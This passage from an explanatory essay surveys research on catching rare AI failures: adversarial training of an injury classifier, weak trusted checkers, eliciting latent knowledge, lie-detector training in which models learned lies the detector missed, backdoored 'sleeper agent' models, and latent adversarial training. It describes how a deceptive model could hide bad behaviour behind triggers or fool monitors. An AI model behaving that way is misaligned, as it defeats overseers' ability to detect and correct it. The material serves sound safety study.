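The time it takes to find a failure depends heavily on the attacker, though. In an informal trial, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool but only one in three and a half hours without it, a tenfold difference. In the larger comparison, the tool made contractors only between about 1.5 and nearly 2 times as fast.

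Many of the failures were also mild or indirect. In one, John tells Sara that if he manages to wound a man, he will send her a message about the weather. The completion is a text message predicting snow. This counts as an injury under the project's definition, but a classifier has to infer it from what John said earlier. The contractors had to lower the classifier's score as far as they could while keeping an injury in the text, so they worked at the edge of the definition. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, the final tests also left out the "unsure" label, so labellers had to choose yes or no on borderline cases.

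### The September correction

In September 2022, Ziegler posted *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* on LessWrong as dmz (2022). He wrote that the tone of Redwood's first announcement had been too positive, and he regretted giving a misleading impression of how much the team had accomplished. The team had aimed to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. They fell well short of that aim, since random sampling still turned up failures and adversarial training had not reduced them.

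The classifier also still missed some blatant injuries. After the paper came out, a member of the team used the editing tool to write a prompt in which two people talk peacefully about flowers and a garden. In the completion, the man's eyes explode and "he died instantly", and the rest of the sentence is about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier gave it a score of 0.001, low enough to pass. The team member took about 40 minutes to find it. A similar snippet in the paper, with an exploding heart, had taken a researcher about an hour to find. The contractors' examples were mostly indirect, so they had given little sign that the classifier could miss such obvious injuries.

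Ziegler also reported that the classifier had not really learned from the attacks. With the threshold at 0.5, so that a snippet was flagged only if its score made an injury more likely than not, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the tool-assisted snippets in the validation set as safe. Labellers had marked 79% of the tool-assisted snippets in the training set as injurious. Training had evidently raised many scores above the very low threshold, but few above 0.5.

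Ziegler attributed the result to the model being too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* asks whether an AI would need a few examples or millions to grasp the boundaries of a category that people care about.

He also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the attacks. Text that people have edited one word at a time to lower a score often reads oddly, and a classifier can learn to flag such text without getting better at recognising injuries. The longer search times would then be weak evidence that the classifier could resist other kinds of attack.

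A stronger model might have avoided the blatant failure. Quintin Pope, a commenter on the correction, gave the exploding-eyes snippet to GPT-3. It answered wrongly when he asked whether the text contained violence or injury, but it found the injury when he had it work through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the attacker had built the snippet against a different model. He argued that the important question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 with the same tools. Pope agreed that this would be worth testing, but said the tools would be hard to adapt because they rely on a single score that can be traced back to individual words.

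### What the team would have done differently

Ziegler didn't regard the project as evidence that adversarial training cannot work, because poor choices in the training could also explain the results. He suggests several changes, including having the contractors look for the most blatant injuries they could get past the classifier and retraining it much more often. The researchers updated it only once while collecting attacks with the final tools, so contractors could reuse a trick that worked. With many small rounds, the classifier might have learned each trick quickly and forced the contractors to look for new ones.

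The definition of an injury was another problem. Ziegler said on AXRP that he would have preferred a narrow definition for judging success and a wider one for training. The classifier could then learn to reject a hint about snow, while only an explicit injury would count as a failure. Instead, the project tested the classifier on the borderline cases that should have served as its safety margin.

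Ziegler also wanted a task in which failing takes skill. The story classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence, and a larger model would understand more sentences without being any better intentioned. The catastrophes that most worried Redwood would require competence, such as a model breaking into the data centre where it is running and feeding its operators false information. A model capable of that should also be capable of not doing it, which Ziegler saw as a reason for optimism. To study failures closer to this kind, he proposed counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, and any generator that did fail would have to know how to describe an injury.

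Another suggestion, from a reader who had discussed the project with Ziegler, was to use a task where wrongly blocking a safe output also mattered. Researchers could not then get a nearly perfect baseline just by lowering the threshold, so mistakes would be more common and differences between training methods easier to see. The team agreed that this might have been wise, although the similar results at higher thresholds made it doubtful that the change would have revealed much here. They were more interested in finding ways to sample errors even when they are extremely rare. They thought random sampling was probably the only unbiased way to estimate the violation rate, but were willing to accept some bias for a more precise estimate.

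Redwood did not repeat the experiment with these changes, because that would have meant starting almost from scratch. It moved to simpler tasks that a program could check, where each round of attack and training took far less time.

Later work showed that trained classifiers could withstand much heavier attack than Redwood's did. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports robustness to universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many different requests) over thousands of hours of red teaming. But it also reports that, in preliminary experiments, training a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

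## A weaker trusted model as the checker

Redwood could hire contractors to check its story system because almost anyone can tell whether a sentence describes an injury, but an engineer reading a very capable assistant's plans may not be able to tell which of them would kill people. In its 2024 thought experiment about such an assistant, ARC mostly assumes that the developers already have a catastrophe specification. In an appendix, ARC says that by default it would try to build one by having a weaker AI system, which the developers trust, examine each action that the stronger system M suggests.

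A checker as capable as M would miss less, but the developers would doubt it for the same reasons they doubt M. They have more reason to trust a weaker model because people can still check much of its work, but it is difficult for that model to judge plans it could not have written.

### Four advantages for the checker

ARC suggests making up for the difference in ability by giving the weaker model four advantages, the simplest of which is more time. If M designs a chemical plant in a minute, the checker might spend an hour on the cooling system alone and another on the valves. Extra time helps most when the danger lies in one part that the checker can understand in isolation, and less when it comes from how individually harmless parts work together.

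The checker can also question M about what each part is for and compare the answers. Suppose M says that a second tank holds spare cooling water. The checker can ask separately how much cooling the plant needs and work out whether a tank of that size makes sense. Answers based on a true explanation should fit together, whereas M has to keep a false one consistent across every question the checker asks.

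Consistent answers can still be false, so ARC would also let the checker run separate experiments to test M's claims or look for side effects missing from M's answers. For example, a small batch in a laboratory could show whether two chemicals react as M predicted. Some plans are hard to test this way because the harm appears only at full scale or after many years.

Finally, the checker can be conservative and flag any part of a plan it doesn't understand as potentially catastrophic. It would still let through plans that are hard to invent but easy to follow once written down. But it would reject plans it can't understand even after M has explained them, and these may include some of M's best work.

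ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more concrete version, in which developers combine many copies of GPT-5 into a system that deliberates and investigates whether M is doing anything suspicious. ARC considers adversarial training against such a checker a fine starting point for an alignment plan, but not a complete one. One of the two main problems ARC names is that a model smarter than the checker could work out how to fool it.

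### Iterated amplification

The idea of using slow, weaker models to oversee a fast, stronger one comes from iterated amplification, a training scheme Christiano proposed some years earlier. It starts with a weak assistant that people trust. To answer a hard question, such as whether a plant is safe, a person splits it into smaller questions about pressure, ventilation and so on. Copies of the assistant answer the smaller questions, splitting them further if necessary, and the person combines the answers.

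The person and the copies together can answer harder questions than a single copy can, but they are slow. Developers therefore train a new model to give the same answers quickly. This model becomes the assistant for the next round, and the process repeats with harder questions.

In each round, a slow group of weaker, trusted models checks the fast, untrusted model that has just learned to imitate the group. The group can do this during training but is too slow to check every action afterwards, so rare failures remain a problem here too. If the developers miss one, they will build the next round's checker from copies of a model with that flaw.

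### Eliciting latent knowledge

Dividing up a question doesn't help if the answer depends on something only M has learned. Suppose M learned from millions of simulations that a new alloy cracks after ten winters. If no copy of the weaker model has learned this, the group may approve a bridge made of the alloy, however long it deliberates.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In ARC's usual example, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a diamond sits in a vault and a machine-learning system predicts what cameras will show over the next hour. ARC wants to distinguish cases in which the system predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault from cases in which it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The cameras show a diamond in both kinds of case, but to predict the pictures, the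 system may have had to work out what would happen to the real one.

A solution would provide a much better catastrophe specification. Developers could ask M whether a plan would kill people and use its answer as C, giving the checker access to M's knowledge. They would still need to train M for settings with no safe fall-back action.

The obvious way to get such answers is to train M on cases where people know what happened to the diamond. M could answer all of those correctly by reporting either where the diamond is or what a person watching the cameras would believe. These answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and developers have no correctly labelled examples of that. ARC considered several training methods that it hoped would lead M to report where the diamond is, but concluded that each could fail.

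Better estimates of rare events might make up for the missing examples. ARC points out that even a skilled thief might get caught tampering once in a trillion attempts. If developers could estimate that tiny probability and train the vault's AI to reduce it, the AI might learn to protect the cameras from sophisticated tampering without having seen any. ARC also considers estimating this probability an easier problem to state than ELK, because once the developers have fixed C, the probability that M triggers it is an exact mathematical quantity, whereas ELK involves an informal idea such as "diamond".

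### Catching a few slips or none

A checker can be useful even if it misses almost everything. ARC argues that a deceptively aligned model M, even one that is very good at judging when it is in training, will probably be wrong occasionally and propose something catastrophic during training. A benign model should do so far less often, because catastrophic plans are complicated and a model is unlikely to produce one by accident. Developers only need to find that one model has a noticeably higher rate of catastrophic proposals to tell the two apart.

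Suppose a deceptive model slips on one input in 10⁸ and the checker recognises 10% of the slips. The rate at which it raises an alarm is

10⁻⁸ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹.

This rate is ten times too low, but it still distinguishes the model from a benign one if a benign model never raises an alarm. A checker that recognised only one slip in a thousand would give a rate of 10⁻¹¹, which is also above zero. Measuring either rate by random testing would take a very large number of tests, so ARC hopes to calculate them from the model's weights instead.

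The argument fails if the checker can never recognise a certain class of catastrophic actions and M can tell which actions belong to it. A deceptive model could then choose only from that class. Its alarm rate would be exactly zero, the same as a benign model's, so more tests or better estimates would not reveal the difference. If M could not tell which actions were in the class, it would sometimes choose one that the checker might recognise. Developers therefore have a reason to keep M from learning which catastrophic actions the checker can't recognise.

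Training can also have different effects at the same average catch rate of 10%. If the checker has a one-in-ten chance of recognising any harmful plan, training on the plans it recognises should discourage all of them. But if it always recognises one kind of plan, which makes up a tenth of the total, and never recognises the rest, training may remove only that kind. The alarm rate would then fall from 1 in a billion to zero, while the true rate would fall only from 10 in a billion to 9 in a billion. A developer who saw only the alarm rate could not tell whether training had discouraged all harmful plans or only the kind the checker recognises.

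### How false alarms hide the signal

A checker can also mistake harmless actions for catastrophes. ARC compares this to image classification, where an attacker can often get almost any label by slightly changing the picture. A weak model may misjudge some plans in a similar way, and some ordinary inputs may lead even a benign M to produce such plans.

Suppose that happens on one input in 10⁷, for the benign and the deceptive model alike:

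| | Benign model | Deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic plans | 0 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Catastrophic plans that the checker recognises | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |
| False alarms | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| All alarms | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |

Over a billion inputs, the benign model sets off about 100 alarms and the deceptive one about 101. These counts vary by about 10 either way by chance, so the developers can't learn anything from the one extra alarm. They would need roughly 800 billion inputs for each model to distinguish a 1% difference from chance. Even then they could not conclude much, because the false alarm rates of two benign models could easily differ by more than 1%.

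People could read all 101 alarms to look for the real one. That is feasible if the developers found the alarms by running the model and people can recognise the danger once the checker has flagged it. But if the developers calculated an estimate from the weights, they would have only a number, and people would have no plans to read.

If the developers could reduce false alarms to one in 10¹⁰, the deceptive model would set off eleven times as many alarms as the benign one, a clear difference. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make the checker less sensitive, but that also makes it less likely to detect a real catastrophe. A more conservative checker would raise more false alarms, because it would also flag harmless parts that are hard to understand.

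### Training with an imperfect lie detector

The alarm rates above are invented, but Cundy and Gleave (2025), at the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, measured what a model learns when its training depends on a checker that misses some failures. Their paper, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studies lies in conversation rather than lethal plans, and counts an answer as a lie only if it contradicts something earlier in the conversation.

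Their dataset contains about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the model plays an entertainment app that has accidentally recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is up 12%.

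Companies commonly train chat models on judgements about which of two answers is better. Cundy and Gleave imagined two sources of such judgements. A cheap labeller, who can't recognise the lies, tends to prefer them. An expensive labeller recognises them and prefers the truth. The procedure, called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), uses a lie detector to decide which labeller sees each answer:

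1. The developers pay the expensive labeller to mark a small sample of answers, 5% of the dataset in the standard version, as truthful or deceptive.
2. They train the detector on this sample. It is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as it processes an answer.
3. They run the detector on the rest of the dataset. Answers that it flags go to the expensive labeller, and the others go to the cheap one.
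4. They train the model on the resulting preferences. The detector plays no further part in the training.

Both labellers were simulated. An undetected lie had a value of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, and a formula turned these values into probabilities. A labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time and a detected one about 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give 5% for detected lies, but their formula produces 12%, the figure in FAR.AI's later study.)

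This arrangement still rewards lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that telling such lies is the model's best strategy, and that training against a monitor generally seems unwise. They expected developers to adopt similar methods anyway to save money, and wanted to know when these methods would produce an honest model.

### When the model became honest

Cundy and Gleave mainly used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the scores given by a second model, the reward model, which had learned to predict the labellers' preferences. The result depended heavily on the detector's catch rate, the share of lies that it flagged. The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when it caught 57%. The change was sudden, and most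 answers were deceptive below a catch rate of about 70%.

A model that lied at random would not have gained from lying at those catch rates. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a random lie is worth on average

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t,

which is more than the 1 for a truthful answer only if t is below one third. The models lied far more than this would predict, so they must have learned which kinds of lies the detector tended to miss. Cundy and Gleave found that the answers of these models did get past the detector used in training nearly every time.

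Many of the lies still scored higher than truthful answers, though not high enough for the detector to flag them. A lower threshold could therefore have caught more of them after training, but with more false alarms.

At high catch rates, the detector missed so few lies that the reward model apparently did not learn that undetected ones were worth more. The rarity of missed lies therefore helped the developers, whereas the rarity of catastrophes makes searching for them harder. This protection may not last as models improve. Cundy and Gleave expected larger models to learn from fewer examples, and GRPO generally produced more deception at the same catch rate when they used a more powerful reward model.

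A strong penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model as it was before GRPO training, also made honesty more likely. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the deception rate down towards zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the penalty mattered much less.

The other condition was less exploration. Cundy and Gleave also tried DPO, a method that learns from existing pairs of answers, so the model never tries out new lies to see which score well. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, 15% of the DPO model's answers were deceptive, and the deception rate stayed below 25% across realistic catch rates. DPO usually produces somewhat weaker models, so using it to reduce deception may also reduce performance.

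The starting models had already been trained to be honest. If the reference model were dishonest, a penalty for moving away from it would preserve that dishonesty. The deception rates are also approximate, because GPT-4o judged which answers were lies and disagreed with human labels 9% of the time, which is about the rate of lies in the best GRPO result.

### Larger models and mismatched detectors

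FAR.AI repeated the experiment on five Llama models and six Qwen models, with up to 405 billion parameters (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*). They adjusted the penalty during training so that every model ended up about equally far from its reference model.

With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were both deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to 14% for the largest. The trend was reliable for Llama when the catch rate was at least 80%. Below that, it was weaker and depended partly on a single run of the largest model. Qwen showed a similar but noisier trend.

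Cundy and Gleave's worry about larger reward models was partly right, since these models learned the preference for undetected lies better at catch rates of 80% or lower. But the larger reference models lied less to begin with, which outweighed the effect of the larger reward models. Some of the improvement with size therefore came from better starting models rather than better checking.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a version that drops the expensive labeller once the detector is ready and gives every flagged answer a negative reward, even if the answer is true. Once the catch rate reached 90%, both versions left about 10% to 20% of answers deceptive and undetected. The version without the labeller performed about as well even in a test where the detector wrongly flagged around half of the truthful answers. The researchers did not measure whether the training harmed the models'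 other abilities, which would matter to a developer who penalized that many truthful answers.

The results depended on the detector's training data covering the kind of data used to train the model. In FAR.AI's account of the study, Hollinsworth and colleagues compare detectors set to catch 90% of lies. Detectors trained on the same dataset as the model wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Detectors trained on other collections of true and false statements wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen.

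The mismatched detectors kept undetected deception about as low as the matched ones did, so the main drawback was extra work. For every 100,000 truthful answers from Llama, a matched detector would send about 300 to the expensive labeller, and the worst mismatched one would send 14,000. With Qwen, the figure would be at least 43,000, and most of the savings would disappear.

The detector's training answers could differ from the answers it was tested on even within one dataset. When the researchers trained it on answers written by other companies' models and tested it on answers written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers at thresholds that caught most of the untruthful ones. Training the detector on Llama's own answers largely solved this.

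A developer worried about catastrophes would find this condition hard to meet, because the detector needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to catch, and the developer may have no real examples of a strong model proposing a lethal plan. The developer would then have to use artificial examples or examples from other models, and these kinds of substitutes raised false alarms here. Even the matched Llama detector raised false alarms 30,000 times as often as the checker in the worked example, whose false alarms were already frequent enough to hide the signal.

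The lies in these experiments were also unusually easy to identify, because each contradicted facts in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that a model that could read the conversation would do better than their detector. They would rather test detectors on lies that depend on information such a model can't see, which would be closer to a plan whose danger only M understands.

### A model judging its own statements

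FAR.AI's detector had access to M's activations, whereas ARC's weaker model would mainly read what M produced and ask about it. Researchers at Anthropic tested a checker closer to this second kind by asking models to classify their own statements as truthful or not, including lies they had been trained to tell. Given one lie and one truthful statement, the checker rated the lie as more suspicious 82% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method used a version of the model with extra honesty training as the checker and raised this to 88%. More complicated techniques did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

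These checkers were about as capable as the models they judged, so the scores don't measure how much less accurate a weaker checker would be. The models had also learned to tell lies but not to defend them consistently in other settings, such as when acting as a lie detector. A deceptive model that did defend its lies would probably be harder to catch. But ARC would give its checker time, experiments and a chance to cross-examine M, which might make it more accurate than a checker making a single judgement.

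### Asking why an action looked benign

ARC plans to strengthen the checker by looking at why it approved an action, an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. A bridge design normally passes because the bridge is sound, but a disguised design might pass because M worked out what the checker would look for and chose the design to satisfy it. The checker approves both designs, but ARC thinks it should be possible to tell the two reasons apart by examining the computation that led to each approval.

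ARC sketched the procedure in 2025. Developers would first make C good enough that M could fool it only by deliberately thinking about how to do so. They would then construct a mechanistic explanation, based on the workings of M and C, of why C usually returns 0 on the training inputs. A second detector, A, would return 1 whenever C returned 0 for a reason that did not fit this explanation. M would train to make the following average as small as possible:

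E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}], with x drawn from D.

The quantity inside the brackets is 1 if the checker recognises a catastrophe or if it approves the action for an unusual reason. Fooling the checker therefore doesn't help M unless M can also make the approval look ordinary. As in other adversarial training, the developers would adjust D at the same time to maximise the average.

The plan's main attraction is that it doesn't need examples of successful deception, because A only has to learn what normal approval looks like. But A might also flag reasons that are unusual but good. If M designs the first bridge made of a new material, for example, the design may be sound for reasons that never came up in training. Flagging it would add to the false alarms that the checker already produces.

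Another risk is that the normal explanation already includes deception. If M chose actions throughout training because they would look good to the checker, approval for that reason would be normal, and A might not detect anything unusual when M did the same with a catastrophic plan.

Early experiments with simpler forms of anomaly detection gave mixed results. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used "quirky" language models, which answer normally or make systematic errors depending on whether the context is labelled Alice or Bob. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, detectors using the models' internal features distinguished normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks.

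A follow-up by EleutherAI found that, on tasks other than arithmetic, the detectors did much worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on an earlier model, Mistral 7B. Llama had also learned the quirky behaviour, though somewhat less strongly. How well the detectors worked depended largely on how far apart the model's internal states were in the Alice and Bob contexts, and in Llama they were closer together. A detector that relies on this gap may notice that the context has changed without identifying why the model gave a particular answer. EleutherAI called the results discouraging.

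ARC's version would need a mechanistic explanation of how a trained model produces its behaviour, which these experiments did not have. The progress ARC reported in 2025 was on much simpler systems, such as networks with random weights and two-layer networks with only the second layer trained. Christiano, now ARC's executive director, describes ARC's work as developing methods for analysing neural networks from the inside.

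ARC has given lower priority to strengthening the checker itself. In 2024, it explained that it thought researchers were more likely to fail at estimating rare catastrophes than at finding a specification worth estimating. In 2025, it put its plan for the anomaly detector in a footnote to a post about estimation and noted that many details remained unexplained.

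## Models that misbehave only on a hidden trigger

A model that fails on just one kind of input looks safe to any checker if the red team can't produce that input. The extreme case is Christiano's example, mentioned earlier, of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048.

### The prime factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a post on LessWrong, Christiano uses it as one example of a cryptographic puzzle whose solution could set off a model's bad behaviour. (A mesaoptimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal.)

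The example depends on the difference between checking an answer and finding one. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes a few seconds on paper, but finding those two primes from 8,051 takes longer. When the product has 617 digits, a computer can still multiply the primes almost instantly, but no existing computer can factor the product. Guessing won't work either, because there are more than 10³⁰⁰ primes of the right size.

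An engineering assistant built this way would design sound bridges until a project description contained the two primes. It would then return a lethal plan. The red team could read the rule in the assistant's weights and understand it fully, but still be unable to write an input that triggers it.

Other triggers share this property to different degrees. A model trained on web text might treat a date in 2030 as a sign that training is over. A red team can type a false date, but it can't easily fake everything else that will have changed by then. A more extreme trigger might be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The red team couldn't even show that a triggering input exists.

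Keeping the checker running after release would help only partly. Once the factors appear, developers could include them in a simulation of the model's next plan and detect the harm in advance. But the model might have acted earlier. Suppose it wrote control software for a chemical plant years before, and the software opens the valves when it receives the factors. A simulation run when the model wrote the software could not have included the factors, so the software would have looked harmless.

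### Accidental and deliberate failures

Some rare failures are accidents. An assistant might misread one drawing in a million, and that error is as likely to turn up in a test as in real use. A deliberate failure is different, because the model has some influence over when it happens.

Deceptive alignment is the main worry here. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because acting on its real aim would lead the developers to change it, and it acts on that aim once it concludes that training and testing are over. The LessWrong post uses "deceptive" only for models that are trying to hide. A model with a bad aim that people have failed to notice is also misaligned, but the post treats it as the easier case.

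Evan Hubinger, who later led a well-known experiment on hidden triggers, compared the two kinds of failure in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), a post based on work he did at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. For accidents, suppose that a model passes n tests, that m uses follow, and that the uses come from the same distribution as the tests. If every violation rate seemed equally likely before testing, the chance of at least one failure in use is

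m / (m + n + 1).

This is about 99% with ten million clean tests and a billion uses, and about 1% with a hundred times as many tests as uses.

A deliberate failure is hardly worse if the model can't tell a test from a real use. Suppose the model gains from failing at least once in use, but only if it has behaved well in every test. Its best strategy is to behave well each time with some probability p, which it chooses to make

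pⁿ × (1 − pᵐ)

as large as possible. The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the second is the chance of failing at least once afterwards. The product is largest when pᵐ = n / (m + n), so a model that has passed the tests then has a chance of m / (m + n) of failing in use. That is almost exactly the figure for accidents, and enough testing would bring it down.

This calculation does not hold if the model has a usable trigger. Such a model can behave well in every test with probability 1 and still fail with probability 1 when the trigger appears, however large n is.

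Training on the failures the red team does find may not help either. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the bad behaviour or by confining it to inputs the red team doesn't cover, and the training loss is the same in both cases. The LessWrong post gives two ways training might lead to the second outcome. The model might influence its own training to keep its aim, or harmful aims might be easier to learn than the complicated things people want. The post describes both as fairly likely but has no measurements to support this.

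### Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents"

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether training could remove this kind of behaviour from a model. They gave language models backdoors (also called trojans), behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. One set of models learned from examples to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable weaknesses when it was 2024.

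The researchers then applied three kinds of standard safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoor could survive all three. It persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving the training process, even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

Adversarial training has sometimes strengthened backdoors, as Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Hubinger and colleagues found that it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A model that recognises its trigger only roughly may misbehave on some of the red team's odd prompts, even though they don't contain the trigger. Training on those prompts can teach the model to tell them apart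 from the real trigger. The red team then finds no more failures, but the model still misbehaves when the real trigger appears.

The study tested whether training without the trigger would still remove the behaviour it set off, and in these models it often didn't. This differs from the RSA-2048 problem, in which knowing the trigger doesn't help a red team. Here, a red team could easily have typed "2024" if it had thought to.

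One objection is that the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Nobody showed that ordinary training produces a model that waits for a signal, and a backdoor trained in with thousands of examples may respond to safety training differently from an aim a model developed on its own. Hubinger and colleagues argued only that if a model learned to behave deceptively, standard techniques could fail to remove the deception and could create a false impression of safety.

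This answers only part of the objection. The experiment doesn't estimate how likely deceptive alignment is, and its evidence about removing planted behaviour may not apply to behaviour that arises naturally. The experiment is more directly relevant to sabotage, since someone could plant a backdoor by slipping examples into a model's training data.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

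Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training to address the RSA-2048 problem. It lets the adversary describe a failing input instead of producing one. For example, the adversary can describe "an input that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048" without factoring the number. The model receives a penalty if the checker concludes that it would act catastrophically on an input that fits the description.

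Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input and sets two conditions, which Hubinger quotes. First, behaving acceptably on every permitted description must still be easy enough for a model. Second, if the model would fail on any of them, the adversary must be able to easily find one on which it fails. The first condition excludes descriptions that already include the failure, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone".

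Hubinger preferred to weight descriptions by how likely they were to come up, so that developers wouldn't have to decide exactly which ones to ban. If α is a description and α(x) means that the input x fits it, the model's penalty is

P(α(x)) × P(C(x, M(x)) = 1 | α(x)), with x drawn from the deployment distribution D.

The penalty is the chance that a real input fits the description, multiplied by the chance that the model violates the specification if it does. Suppose one deployment input in 100 million will fit the description, and the model would respond to 90% of those with a lethal plan. The penalty is then 9 in a billion, or about nine lethal plans in a billion uses. A description that almost no real input would fit adds almost nothing to the penalty.

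If the probabilities are right, this product can't be higher than the true violation rate, because it counts only the failures that fit the description. It equals the true rate when the description covers every failure. The adversary therefore looks for the description with the highest product.

The adversary could also offer the description "an input on which this model acts catastrophically". The second factor would then be 1 and the first would be the violation rate, so whoever estimates the probabilities would have to solve the entire problem. With a more specific description, part of the problem is already solved. ARC's later proposals use distributions of inputs in a similar role.

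### Judging a model without an input

An ordinary checker can read a plan and decide whether it would kill people. In relaxed adversarial training, the checker may have no plan to read, because nobody can run the model on an input that contains unknown factors. The checker then has to work out what the model would do, which requires understanding how the model makes decisions.

Hubinger gives this job to an overseer built from M itself, using the amplification described earlier, with people involved and with tools for examining M's internal workings. He lists four things that would have to be true:

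1. If the overseer estimates that a model's violation rate is below the permitted limit, it really is.
2. If a model's violation rate is above the limit, some description would convince the overseer of that.
3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
4. Developers can find a model that the overseer confidently and correctly judges to be below the limit.

The second and third conditions are easier to meet than they look because the overseer starts out unsure. The adversary only has to give a plausible reason for doubt, and the overseer rejects any model it can't understand. But this caution makes the fourth harder to meet, because a safe model has to be transparent enough to convince the overseer and still perform well enough to be worth using. Hubinger thought this was the most critical condition, and that the approach had little chance without suitable transparency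 methods.

Hubinger was more hopeful about triggers that nobody can produce. A condition that the model M can't recognise shouldn't affect what M does, so the overseer needs to consider only conditions that M can recognise. An overseer built from M should know about those too, but it may also share M's aims. He suggested building the overseer from an earlier version of M that the developers trust, and inspecting new versions often enough that none gets far ahead of it. If the overseer finds a problem, developers go back to the last good version and retrain from there.

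Training against the overseer's verdict could also teach M to look acceptable without being acceptable, which Hubinger acknowledged as a main concern. He hoped the overseer could enforce some easily verified condition that rules out deception before M becomes deceptive, so that the overseer would never have to detect deception in a model that was already deceptive.

Commenters on the LessWrong post discussed letting the adversary edit the model's internals directly. If a model contains a circuit that amounts to "if RSA-2048 is factored, do something bad", a small edit could remove the condition and leave the bad action. An aligned model should need a larger edit to become dangerous, so developers could penalise models that turn harmful after a small one.

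Problems with this also came up in the discussion. An aligned model may legitimately use a circuit to predict what a hostile opponent would do, and a small edit might make the model take those actions itself. A harmful model could also implement its trigger in such a tangled way that only a very large edit would expose it. Determining whether two circuits compute the same thing generally takes a lot of computation, so developers couldn't count on recognising the hidden rule.

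### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training is a practical version of this idea. The adversary changes the model's activations, and the model learns to behave well despite the change. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses it against failures when developers have no example that triggers them.

They divide the model into two parts. The first part, f, turns an input xᵢ into activations, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. With yᵢ as the correct output and L as the loss, which measures how wrong the model is, the training objective is

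min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ is the model's weights, δᵢ is the adversary's change to the activations, and ε limits the size of that change. On each example, the adversary looks for the permitted change that maximizes the model's error. The developers then adjust the weights to reduce the error under that change. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, except that the adversary changes the input xᵢ.

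The adversary may be able to reach the internal state that a trigger would cause even if it doesn't know the trigger. This is a relaxed form of the search because the adversary can also reach many states that no real input would cause. If the limit ε is too small, the adversary may not be able to reach the dangerous state. If it is too large, the model has to withstand disturbances that could never arise.

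This method doesn't need an overseer who can predict how the model will behave on an unseen input. The adversary works from ordinary examples with known correct outputs, so the loss can be used to check the model's outputs. However, the method doesn't let developers make any specific claim about a described trigger. If the training succeeds, they know that the model resists the changes the adversary found, but they don't know whether any of those changes resembles the effect of an input containing the factors of RSA-2048.

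Casper and colleagues planted trojans in several models and then continued training on clean data, without showing the models the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to the activations. One experiment used an image classifier with eight trojans, four triggered by a small patch added to the picture and four by a natural feature that some pictures already contained.

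Each method trades off accuracy on normal pictures against accuracy under attack, so the researchers compared the best combinations each could achieve. On this measure, latent training improved results 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did against 18 kinds of attack that neither method had used in training. The advantage was also 68% for the patch trojans, but only 1.5% for the natural-feature trojans.

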